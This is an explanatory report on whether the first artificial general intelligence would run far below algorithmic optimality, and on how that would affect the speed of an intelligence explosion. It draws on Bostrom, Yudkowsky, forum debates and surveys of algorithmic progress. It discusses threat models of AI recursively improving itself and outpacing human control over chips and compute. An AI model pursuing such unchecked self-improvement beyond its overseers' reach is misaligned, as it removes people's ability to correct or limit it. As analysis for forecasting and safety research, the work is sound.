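# Whether an early artificial general intelligence would start far from algorithmic optimality, and what that means for takeoff speed

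## What the claim says and how takeoff speed is defined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a human professional. Researchers disagree about how quickly AI would improve after the first AGI. One argument for very rapid improvement is that the first AGI will use its computers inefficiently, because its designers will have stopped at the first set of algorithms that worked. On this view, other algorithms could do the same thinking with a thousandth or a millionth of the computation, and an AGI that found them could become far more capable without new chips or a more complicated design. Critics reply that a first version may not be far from what is computationally possible, or that the remaining gains may be slow to find or may need more computing power.

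Algorithmic optimality means that no other algorithm could do the same task with meaningfully less computation, data or memory. The distance to the limits is how many times more efficient AI software could still become. Writers usually give this distance in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million.

### Four premises

The argument rests on four premises:

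1. The first AGI is far from algorithmic optimality.
2. Better software can close much of the gap by itself, without more or better chips.
3. The AGI, or a large number of copies of it, is able to find the improvements.
4. It finds them quickly.

A fast takeoff by this route needs all four conditions, and each can fail while the others hold. For example, if the first AGI already runs within a factor of three of the best achievable software, it can gain at most a factor of three from better software, however good and fast it is at programming. Or if vastly better algorithms exist but help only in training runs too large for any existing data centre, software improvements alone cannot remove the inefficiency.

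Improvements can also exist without anyone being able to find them. A commenter under *Why AI may not foom*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong ("foom" is slang for a very rapid takeoff), pointed out that finding the most efficient program for a given problem is uncomputable in general, meaning that no procedure can do it for every problem. There is therefore no guarantee of reaching the limit. This is a fairly weak objection to the third premise, since programmers routinely speed up particular programs without such a guarantee.

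Takeoff speed also depends on how fast the software improves, and the same post gives a deliberately simple estimate of that rate. In its scenario, AI research begins in 2000 and produces, in 2080, an AGI that does research as fast as all the world's AI researchers combined. The AGI's software embodies eighty years of work, and it adds one more year's worth each year. This is growth of a little over 1 per cent a year, or a doubling time of around 58 years by the post's calculation. Such a takeoff would be slow even if the software were a million times short of the limits. However, that doubling time now looks much too long. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the doubling time of AI software at roughly one year, with humans doing the research.

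AI could also grow powerful by routes that do not depend on wasteful software. One is a hardware overhang, a stock of existing computers large enough to run many copies of a powerful AI, or to run it much faster, as soon as the software exists. The 2023 forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* and the discussion under it grant that AI near the limits would still end up with far more cognitive power than people, because it could run faster and use more memory and data. In that case, growth would depend on resources that people might be able to ration. The dispute matters largely because control over chips gives less control over takeoff if large gains are available on fixed hardware.

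### What counts as takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In this report, a fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The LessWrong wiki's entry *AI Takeoff* also gives years or decades for a slow takeoff, which it calls "soft". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book set the terms for much of the later discussion, defined a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. An eight-month takeoff is therefore fast in this report but moderate by Bostrom's definition.

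Definitions also differ on when takeoff starts, which causes more confusion than the labels do. Bostrom measures it from the point when a machine matches an individual human in general reasoning. Davidson starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends at 100 per cent. Davidson's median for that period is about three years. For the later period, from AGI to AI that very significantly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, Davidson's best guess is less than a year. Davidson's estimate of takeoff speed therefore depends on which period "takeoff" refers to. The argument from waste mainly concerns the later one.

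Software progress means every improvement in AI that does not come from more or better chips, including better algorithms, data and training methods. To add it up with hardware, Davidson uses effective compute:

effective compute = software efficiency × physical computation

The unit of physical computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Researchers measure a training run in total FLOP and hardware in FLOP per second. If one FLOP with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, a company that trains on the same chips in both years has ten times the effective compute in 2025. Using effective compute as a measure means assuming, as Davidson acknowledges, that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only lower that amount. The measure can't account for a new algorithm that does something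 older algorithms couldn't do with any amount of computation.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes a loop in AI software as the classic version. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a leading advocate of the fast-takeoff view, compared the loop to compound interest in the 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*. A constant investment in a bond yields returns that accumulate linearly, *y = mt*. If the investor puts the returns into more bonds, *dy/dt = my*, and the total grows exponentially, as *e^(mt)*. Yudkowsky argued that a whole chain of such loops should either peter out or run away, and that only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would produce a speed that humans could follow. A commenter objected that *m* can take any value, so the equation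 doesn't distinguish fast takeoff from slow. The objection is correct about the equation, but Yudkowsky's forecast also requires the rate of return to rise as the AI improves, whereas the bond's rate is fixed.

### Efficiency in training, in running and in the use of data

A single figure for the distance to the limits obscures at least three separate quantities. Training efficiency concerns the computation needed to produce a model, running efficiency concerns the computation each copy uses while it works, and data efficiency concerns the number of examples a system needs to learn something.

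Data efficiency and energy efficiency can differ, and *AI self-improvement is possible*, another forum post, compares people and machines on each separately. Large language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which suggests a large gap in data efficiency. The post also notes that a brain uses about 20 watts and a modern graphics chip uses much more. This energy comparison is harder to interpret because it combines the efficiency of the algorithm with that of the brain or chip that runs it, and only a gap in the algorithm counts as room for software progress.

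Efficiency in running, in training and in learning from data affects takeoff in different ways. If an AGI cuts the compute needed to run it by a factor of ten, ten times as many copies can immediately work on the same computers. A tenfold cut in training compute helps only once somebody has trained the next model. Data efficiency matters most where new data arrive slowly from outside the computer, as with laboratory experiments. A system might run at close to the efficiency limit but need a thousand times more data than an optimal learner, and it would then gain little from rewriting its own code for speed.

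An algorithm can often save data by using more computation, so *How Smart Are Humans?* frames the question in terms of Pareto optimality. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal when no other does better on one resource without doing worse on another. For strong self-improvement on fixed resources, the first AGI must be very far from Pareto-optimal in all the tasks that matter, because a single task where improvement is hard could limit progress on the rest.

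### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom wrote the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so when it is high, a given effort achieves little. Bostrom presented the relation as qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. The relation is useful because it separates who does the improving from how hard the improving is.

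The effort comes from three places: the AI itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the AI's contribution exceeds the other two together. If the AI does all the work and recalcitrance stays constant, capability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as capability rises, growth is faster still. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, a system doubles its capability every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months the system is a thousand times more capable. The formula reaches infinity at month 18, but Bostrom notes that physical limits would stop a real system from doing so.

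The distance to the limits enters through recalcitrance. A commenter under *Why AI may not foom* gave the simplest case: a program that is 25 per cent efficient can double its efficiency twice, and then it is done. That is a statement about how far improvement can go. To see the effect on speed, take two AIs that do all their own improvement and whose research ability is proportional to the efficiency of their software. One starts at a quarter of the limit and the other at a millionth. Let recalcitrance rise as either approaches its limit, so that

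*dI/dt = (ln 2) × I × (1 − I/L)*

where *I* is efficiency relative to the start, *L* is the limit on the same scale and *t* is time in months. Far from any limit, efficiency then doubles every month.

| Gain over starting efficiency | Limit at 4 times the start | Limit at 1,000,000 times the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 months | 1.0 month |
| 3 times | 3.2 months | 1.6 months |
| 3.6 times | 4.8 months | 1.8 months |
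| 1,000 times | never | 10.0 months |

Takeoff speed depends on whether the limits are close. The nearby limit caps the total gain and also slows the AI down from the beginning, so tripling takes twice as long. Moving the far limit from a million to a billion changes almost nothing in the first ten months. Yudkowsky made the same point in *Hard Takeoff*, arguing that finite limits don't undermine the forecast of a hard takeoff if they are very high relative to human brains.

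The monthly doubling in this example is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the initial doubling time were eight years, the AI that starts far from its limit would need about eighty years for its thousandfold gain. Recalcitrance could also rise long before the AI nears its limit, if the easy discoveries come first and the rest are hard to find.

Bostrom thought it was difficult to predict how hard algorithmic improvement would be for the first human-level AI, but he allowed that software might offer fairly accessible gains of orders of magnitude. In *Superintelligence 6 Intelligence explosion kinetics*, part of the LessWrong reading group on his book, one participant doubted that such gains would still be available. The participant argued that developers use whatever improvements they can get on the way to human level, so it would be surprising if easy ones remained.

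### History of the argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the argument from waste. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind. Good assumed that better designs existed but did not specify how much better they could be. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, later published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected gradual change and pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968 while building tools meant to help it build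 better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. This is a reason to doubt that improvements would be found quickly, but it doesn't address how many there are to find.

The claim about optimality appeared in forum discussions. In 2013, a commenter under *Why AI may not foom* argued that the first AGI would use many suboptimal algorithms "almost by definition of 'first'". In a 2023 exchange under *How Smart Are Humans?*, this became an explicit condition, and its author added that nobody knows whether it holds. Economists' growth models have since quantified the question, beginning with Davidson's report. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) continued that work, arguing from empirical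 evidence that the feedback from automated AI research could outweigh diminishing returns.

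## Theoretical arguments about how inefficient a first system would be

Nobody can measure how far an AGI is from algorithmic optimality before one exists, so the theoretical arguments start from evidence available now, mainly the record of first attempts at hard problems and the design of the human brain.

### The argument from being first

The commenter under *Why AI may not foom* who expected suboptimal algorithms "almost by definition" gave two reasons. First, whatever separates a general AI from earlier, narrower programs must be new, and the harder the missing pieces are, the more difficult the new algorithms will be. Second, engineers rarely find an optimal algorithm for a complicated problem at the first attempt. Even sorting a list, a seemingly simple problem with exact solutions, has a hundred or so algorithms, and the best choice depends on the application and the hardware. Optimal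 algorithms are even harder to find for problems with only approximate solutions. The commenter knew researchers working on Bayesian inverse problems, which involve reasoning back from measurements to their probable causes. Most still used variants of Monte Carlo (random sampling), while agreeing that people use Monte Carlo until they know the right method.

Another participant replied, correctly, that an imperfect program need not have much room for improvement. This is the main weakness of the argument. People can nearly always improve on a first attempt at a hard problem, but that would be true whether the first AGI were 10 per cent or a million times less efficient than the best possible software.

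The new part of an AGI may also be small. If developers reach AGI by enlarging and adjusting systems they already sell, most of its computation will go through components they have spent years making more efficient. The argument that first versions are inefficient would then apply only to the new components. *Why AI may not foom* raises a related problem: thinking may consist of many different processes that share the computation fairly evenly, so that speeding up one of them would barely speed up the whole system. If twenty processes each take 5 per cent of the running time, and the AGI makes nineteen of them a thousand times faster, the whole system becomes just under twenty times faster, because the last process takes as long as before.

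How far the first AGI would be from optimal efficiency also depends on how developers build it. The forum post *The first AI probably won't be very smart* argued against an intelligence explosion partly on the ground that imitating a brain takes a lot of computation. One of the world's largest computers had needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, so the first AIs would probably think slowly. A commenter replied that simulating a brain takes far more computation than running the brain's algorithms directly, just as simulating the silicon in a processor takes far more than running the program. If so, slowness in a first AGI that simulated a brain would be a sign of great inefficiency, since much faster software could do the same thinking. Another commenter expected human-level AI to need all of its hardware's speed from the start, but software can use all of a computer's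 speed and still be doing unnecessary work.

### Large gains without a more complicated program

Sorting shows that the room for improvement can be large and can run out abruptly. Suppose a program must sort a million items using only comparisons between two items at a time. Insertion sort and merge sort can each do this in a couple of dozen lines of code. Insertion sort takes each item in turn and moves it back past the larger ones. On average an item passes half of those already in order, which makes about *n*²/4 comparisons for *n* items, or 2.5 × 10¹¹ for a million. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. It needs about *n* log₂ *n* comparisons, or 2 × 10⁷ for a million items.

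For a million items, replacing insertion sort with merge sort cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of more than 10,000, on the same computer and without a more complicated design. No other algorithm can cut the comparisons by that factor again. A list of *n* items can be in *n*! different orders, and each comparison has two possible outcomes, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Any method that always works therefore needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons, which is about 1.85 × 10⁷ for a million items, and merge sort is already within 10% of that minimum.

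The gain also depends on the size of the problem. For ten items, insertion sort makes about 30 comparisons on average, and the best possible method needs 22. An engineer who tested only short lists would conclude that insertion sort had little room for improvement.

A single idea could improve an AGI enormously if its core methods resemble insertion sort, but almost not at all if they resemble merge sort. We can't determine which it will be from the argument from being first. Even a proven minimum depends on how the task is defined. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a program can sort numbers or strings without comparing them. Radix sort distributes items by their digits, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of items. The minimum of 1.85 × 10⁷ applies to sorting by comparison, and a program that uses more information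 about its data can avoid it.

### The objection from Kolmogorov complexity

Some critics object that no program can produce a more intelligent successor, because no program can write anything more complex than itself. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If program P writes program Q, then a description of P also describes Q, because running P produces Q. Q's complexity therefore can't exceed P's by more than a small constant.

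The computer scientist Matt Mahoney extended this bound to a chain of programs in which each writes the next. The first program and the number *n* are enough to specify the *n*th program, so complexity grows by at most about log₂ *n* bits. After a million rewrites, the newest program would be at most about 20 bits more complex than the first. Such bounds are among the computational limits that might restrict self-improving software, a subject Yampolskiy examines in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*.

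The bound is sound, but the objection also depends on the false assumption that a better AI must be more complex. The forum post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers a version of the objection from Twitter. A commenter there compared two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and joins them with straight lines. The other uses a parabola calculated from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program is simpler and predicts better. The post argues more generally that an ideal reasoner can have a short description, while a bad one can have a very long description because it must include all the particular ways the reasoner goes wrong.

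Yudkowsky had earlier argued in *Complexity and Intelligence* that Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of ability. Adding random bits to a program raises its complexity as quickly as possible but does not make it better at anything. Conversely, a 400-bit program might encode simple laws of physics and, with unlimited time and memory, simulate a universe in which civilisations arise and do mathematics. By the formal definition, that universe and everything its inhabitants learn would contain only 400 bits of complexity, the same as the program.

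Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, which is what the argument from waste is about. Another commenter gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero after one game and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games have practically the same complexity, because their source code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games, but only one of them can play well today. Similarly, merge sort is no more complex than insertion sort in any relevant sense, so a machine limited to programs of that length could still switch from insertion sort to merge sort.

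Some participants defended the objection by assuming that the first AI is already the shortest program that predicts the world as well as it does, so any better predictor would have to be longer. This assumes a kind of optimality from the start. One participant replied that a first AI written by people is unlikely to be the shortest program at its level.

The objection is correct in one respect, because an AI can learn some facts only by observation. If someone tosses a coin in another room, an AI can't work out how it landed by improving itself or building a smarter successor. But most systems have access to a lot of information they haven't used. When the discussion took place, a commenter doubted that any AI had watched the 100,000 years of video on YouTube, and an AI that knows the axioms of mathematics has not drawn every conclusion from them. The limit matters mainly for improvements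 that need new facts from slow experiments.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

A program can clearly improve on itself, but the question is how much it gains by doing so repeatedly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking an AI gets when it uses its thinking to obtain better algorithms or more computing power.

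Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942. A reaction grows exponentially if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1. The Chicago reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same *k* from immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each return takes as well as how large it is. An AI would wait much less time for returns from rewriting software than from building a chip factory.

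Yudkowsky described three possible worlds. If *k* is well below 1, AI "fizzles". For example, if an AI gains only log(*w*) units from putting *w* units of work into improving itself, a million units yield about 14, and reinvesting those adds almost nothing. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth as new technologies have sped up the world economy. If *k* is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, there is an intelligence explosion.

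Yudkowsky favoured the intelligence explosion, which requires an AI to make major gains by doing better computer science than its inventors, using computers it already has or can soon rent. According to a footnote, software would come first because quick returns can be reinvested. An investment that grows by 0.1 per cent an hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the returns are reinvested, so it is much better than one that grows a hundredfold in a year.

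The evidence for high returns came mainly from human evolution. If intelligence became steadily harder to improve, each step from earlier hominids to modern humans should have taken much longer than the one before, and Yudkowsky saw no sign of this in the fossil record. Evolution is also very inefficient. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of 500,000 this takes about 875 generations. If a process this slow could keep improving brains without foresight, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to do better.

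A human brain is only around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so most of the difference in ability probably comes from better algorithms rather than more hardware. Yudkowsky added that the brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, so if better neural algorithms had brought quickly diminishing returns, evolution could have saved energy by shrinking the brain while keeping the same abilities. Hominid brains grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made additional neurons more worthwhile.

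This evidence counts against a barrier to progress below human level, but it is weaker evidence about progress above that level. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the returns are hard to quantify, since fossils preserve skull sizes and tools but not reasoning ability. *Why AI may not foom* raised a further objection that seems to me more serious for the argument from waste. Evolution could improve the density, connections and speed of neurons at the same time as the mental algorithms, and these gains may have multiplied one another. An AI on fixed hardware can improve only its software, so it might not get returns as steady as evolution's.

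### Humans as barely intelligent enough

Another evolutionary argument is that humans are about as unintelligent as a species can be and still build a technological civilisation. A commenter under *How Smart Are Humans?* phrased this as a saying that if humans had been able to take over the world with less intelligence, "they would have done so earlier". Hominid intelligence rose gradually over millions of years, and civilisation followed almost immediately on that timescale. Humans should therefore be close to the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires, and there is no reason for that minimum to be the maximum possible.

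Yudkowsky added evidence from psychology. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second by a crude estimate. People play chess with visual systems that evolved for tasks such as spotting predators. The chess program Deep Rybka 3 played far better than Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, while using 2.8 billion operations per second, millions of times fewer than the estimate for the brain.

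These comparisons show that brains are badly suited to some tasks, but a chess program can only play chess, and a person who needs to multiply can use a calculator. The relevant task for takeoff is AI research. On that task, another commenter under *How Smart Are Humans?* argued more convincingly that evolution has had almost no time to adapt brains to programming and mathematics, because both are so recent.

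The saying that humans are only just intelligent enough for civilisation does not show that they use their computation badly, as the argument from waste requires. A brain could have that minimal intelligence while making nearly perfect use of its energy and slow neurons. An AI that surpassed it would then need more or faster hardware, because better algorithms would add little. A wasteful brain would not prove that the first AGI is wasteful either, since developers might avoid the brain's faults from the beginning.

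### Language as a gain that happens once

The usual evidence that better mental algorithms can produce enormous gains is the difference between humans and other apes, whose brains are broadly similar even though only humans have gone to space. *How Smart Are Humans?* offers another explanation. Humans might be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, but the only ones with an innate ability to use complex language. Language lets people exchange ideas and accumulate knowledge over generations, which could account for most of their success. If so, the step from apes to humans would be no guide to the step from humans to AI, because an AI can't acquire language a second time.

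The direct evidence on how language affects intelligence is poor. The post discusses Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully learned a first language. When she was 14, some researchers put her mental age between five and eight, but she had also suffered severe abuse, so nobody can separate out the effect of language. The argument, however, needs only the more plausible claim that language is a great advantage at any level of intelligence. The author would not be surprised if orangutans with language eventually outcompeted humans without it.

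Yudkowsky considered this possibility seriously in 2013. If a civilisation's progress depends on how much thinking its members can combine, then moving from no sharing of knowledge to 1 per cent of perfect sharing might matter far more than moving from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. A thousand individuals who share a little could outperform a hundred million who share nothing, but even perfect sharing might not let a thousand outperform a hundred million who share a little. Against this, he asked why the printing press, which only improved an existing ability to share, seemed to bring larger gains than speech or writing had.

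Yudkowsky was more sceptical of a related idea, that humans have crossed a threshold of general intelligence beyond which any mind can understand anything. Some people never manage to learn linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could simulate by hand a mind that understands it, but still wouldn't understand it themselves. Yudkowsky argued that every improvement happens only once, as with the invention of the steam engine. It would be odd if all the large ones were in the past, when humans still can't rewrite their own mental software or move onto larger hardware.

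Commenters under *How Smart Are Humans?* made a similar reply about communication. They argued that human language is a slow and lossy way to pass on skills, and that training a student to match an exceptional expert often fails, whereas an AI could copy the expert exactly and two AIs might merge. Another commenter thought that a genius running 10,000 times faster on 10,000 processors would amount to a god. The post's author agreed that AIs would have these advantages, but most of them do not depend on more efficient algorithms. The language argument thus weakens one important piece of evidence for large algorithmic gains, but it doesn't show that there are none.

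### Missed discoveries and computational limits

Researchers' own record may be a better test than apes. A participant in the discussion of *Why AI may not foom* argued that any major insight into intelligence would probably be simple, and that somebody would probably have found a simple insight by now. A commenter under *How Smart Are Humans?* gave a counterexample from neural networks, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a simple function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A paper in *Nature* explained one of its advantages in 2000. By the commenter's account, the field ignored it until rediscovering it between 2009 and 2011, and had adopted it almost everywhere by 2015. The commenter thought the discovery should have been made in the early 1970s.

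The commenter considered human performance at AI research "abysmal" and argued that an AI could get a large initial boost by reading all the neglected papers and trying their ideas. The commenter added that automated machine learning, a field that develops ways for software to choose network designs and training settings, had produced too many promising methods for any person to keep track of. However, the commenter allowed that self-improvement might level off after the first boost.

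Yudkowsky made a broader case that civilisation uses its brainpower inefficiently. Seven billion people with 10¹⁴ synapses each, firing about 100 times a second, perform nearly 10²⁶ operations per second, but very little of this goes into any one scientific problem. Most people are not scientists, and scientists spend years at school, sleep, deal with bureaucracy, repeat work others have done and have to communicate by speech and writing. Yudkowsky therefore suspected that a well-funded project could buy enough computing power to compete with the effort that remains.

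Yudkowsky cited the chess match in which Kasparov beat a large online team called The World. By Yudkowsky's count, Kasparov's 10¹⁴ closely connected synapses defeated 10¹⁸ that were linked only through discussion. According to a later note in the paper, Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum during the game, which substantially weakens the example. The general point about civilisation is also better evidence that an AGI could overtake human researchers than that its own software would be inefficient. It is only indirect evidence of how far that software would be from optimal, because it relies on wasteful researchers being likely to have overlooked good algorithms.

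*How Smart Are Humans?* asks what humans are being compared with when they are called "abysmal." The information-theoretic limit is the most anyone could conclude from the available data with unlimited computation. The computational limit, which is the most anyone could conclude with a realistic amount, can be far lower. For example, the simplest explanation of a dataset is often the best, but no procedure can find the simplest program for every dataset. Even in restricted versions of the problem, the computation required appears to grow exponentially. Any reasoner with a lot of data must therefore process most of it crudely and guess which parts deserve attention. Even an AI at the computational limit would miss things that look obvious in hindsight.

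This distinction undermines many arguments that begin with a list of human mistakes. ReLU is a harder case for the critic. The paper was in print and testing the function took little compute, so the size of the calculation doesn't explain why researchers missed it. The critic can answer that researchers had no way of knowing which of many thousands of obscure papers to test. The disagreement is then about how much work the search takes. If an AI could test neglected ideas with little work, the many late discoveries would suggest that many gains are still available. But if most of those ideas fail and each test needs a large training run, the same history is compatible with researchers having already searched about as well as they could.

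### Hard problems and the brain's own efficiency

The critic argues that some tasks are hard for every algorithm. Drawing conclusions from data and making plans are computational tasks, and each requires some minimum amount of computation, even if nobody knows how much. *How Smart Are Humans?* uses the example of a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a logical formula. Engineers can speed up such programs in many ways. But unless P = NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, no SAT solver can handle all formulas in a time that grows only as a power of their length.

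The author concluded from this that self-improvement can be strong and sustained only if the human brain, and not just the first AGI, is far from Pareto-optimal. The author suggested that the brain may already be within a "small-ish polynomial factor" of optimal for most mental tasks, in which case an AI couldn't find a vastly better way to think.

A fast takeoff does not require the brain to be inefficient. If the brain were perfectly efficient and the first AGI needed a thousand times as much computation to do the same work, the AGI could still become a thousand times more efficient before it matched the brain. The brain's efficiency determines whether improvement can continue beyond that point. How far the first AGI will be from the brain's efficiency is an empirical question.

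A "polynomial factor" can also be larger than it sounds. Insertion sort is within a polynomial factor of optimal, yet on a million items it does more than 10,000 times the necessary work. Computer scientists ignore such factors when they classify problems by difficulty, but the factors matter to a company that pays for the computers.

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* develops this kind of reply at length. It mainly responds to the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that intelligence is probably too hard to improve for a runaway to occur. Naam reasoned that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could build a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern pointed out that the AI could copy itself, easily producing a successor as intelligent as itself.

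The essay's more general reply is that proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, which practical systems rarely need. The travelling salesman problem, which requires finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of computational difficulty, yet researchers have found optimal routes for as many as 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they found a route within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. SAT solvers also often succeed on enormous formulas. One planning program handled nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time taken to translate the problem into a formula.

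These examples show that a problem can be hard in the worst case and still leave room for improvement. They also show human programmers getting very close to the best possible answer, so a later AI could gain little in the quality of the route, though it could still find the route with less computation. Gwern also replies that a powerful AI could obtain more computers, but this doesn't support a claim about fixed resources. The essay's point about constant factors does support such a claim. As problems grow, two programs can slow down at the same rate while one remains a hundred times faster, because it is better written or uses the computer's memory more efficiently.

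Gwern also argued that small advantages can have large consequences. In 2016, the leading chess program had a rating of 3358, while world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882. Under the standard formula, the program would score on average about 94 per cent of the points against him. If draws were impossible, it would have about a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. An AGI near the limits of efficiency might therefore still beat its rivals consistently after a modest improvement. It would be powerful without making the long series of software gains that the argument from waste predicts.

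## How far long-studied algorithms turned out to be from their limits

Algorithms for problems outside AI have a longer history. Programmers have spent decades improving ways to sort lists, plan production and simulate physics, and comparing their early methods with later ones gives a rough idea of how much a first working method can be improved. For a few problems, mathematicians have also proved how good any method could be.

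### Gains in textbook algorithms

In the widest survey, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. They sorted these into 113 families, each containing the algorithms for one problem. A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the family's worst-case time complexity, or how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input in the worst case. Replacing insertion sort with merge sort would count, but making a program twice as fast at every input size would not.

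Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, even for large inputs, while 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average. The fast improvers are typically families whose first algorithm took exponential time and whose later ones did not. One example is the problem of arranging entries in a search tree so that looking them up takes as few steps as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to the cube of the number of entries, *n*, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to about *n* log *n*, which was still the record fifty years later. Such progress comes in rare jumps, and the average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

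The gain also grows with the size of the input. For inputs of a thousand items, the median algorithm family improved by 6 per cent a year, and only 18 per cent of families improved faster than computer chips did. For a billion items, the median was 28 per cent a year, and 43 per cent of families improved faster than chips.

The largest gains are a poor guide to how much the first AGI's algorithms could improve. Many of the first algorithms in the survey were brute-force methods, and the exponential ones would have been too slow to use on inputs of even moderate size. An AGI that works on existing computers can't rely on exponential methods for most of its thinking, so its designers will already have made the kind of improvement that produced the largest gains.

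Sherry and Thompson suggest that some of the families that barely improved may already have been optimal, while others may have received little attention or remained intractable. An AGI could gain nothing by working on its own algorithms if they were already optimal, but it might gain a great deal if researchers had merely neglected them. The survey can't distinguish these cases. It does show that progress slowed after the 1970s, when researchers improved 34 per cent of the families then known. The share fell in later decades. Possible reasons include that the easy discoveries had run out and that researchers had turned to approximate methods.

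### Gains in running speed

In an earlier survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked directly at performance to learn how software might improve after AGI arrives. The survey collected running times, ratings and records from logic problems, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. In the areas where Grace could separate the effects of algorithms and hardware, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware.

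The most careful part of the survey covers SAT solvers, programs that compete on published sets of logical formulas. Grace took the 189 industrial and handcrafted formulas that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011 and that somebody had solved, and compared the best time any solver achieved on each. On average, the best time fell by 35 per cent in two years, or 19 per cent a year, but results varied widely. Some formulas were solved almost instantly the second time, some took longer than before, and about 6 per cent changed by less than 1 per cent. Harder formulas improved more, with those that had taken over 100 seconds improving by 24 per cent a year, compared with 9 per cent for those that had taken less than one second. In a separate set of historical tests, no solver from 1994 to 2008 could finish one particular formula within the time limit.

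Progress was much faster in mixed integer programming, the problem of finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. Successive versions of one commercial solver, released between 1991 and 2007, roughly doubled in speed every year on a set of 1,852 real-world problems. At that rate a thousandfold gain takes ten years, compared with about 33 years at the rate of the SAT solvers.

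Grace warned that the faster figure is less representative, because people had noticed this kind of optimisation after it improved so much. Competitions planned in advance are better evidence than success stories picked out afterwards. The same warning applies to the original example behind the argument from being first. The commenter who expected the first AGI's algorithms to be suboptimal pointed out that recompiling an old physics program with a modern compiler might make it only eight times faster, whereas a modern program for the same problem would be about a thousand times faster. The evidence was a graph of fusion simulations in the U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2004).

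The graph covers only one kind of simulation, which was not chosen at random. Keyes writes in *Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* that the report grew out of a workshop where the department asked more than 300 computational scientists what they would do with a hundred or a thousand times more computing power. Grace thought the report's examples were probably chosen to show progress. In another of those examples, better algorithms made simulations of magnetic "spin" systems ten million times faster between 1970 and 1995, while better hardware made them a thousand times faster. These cases show that gains of three to seven orders of magnitude can happen, but not how often.

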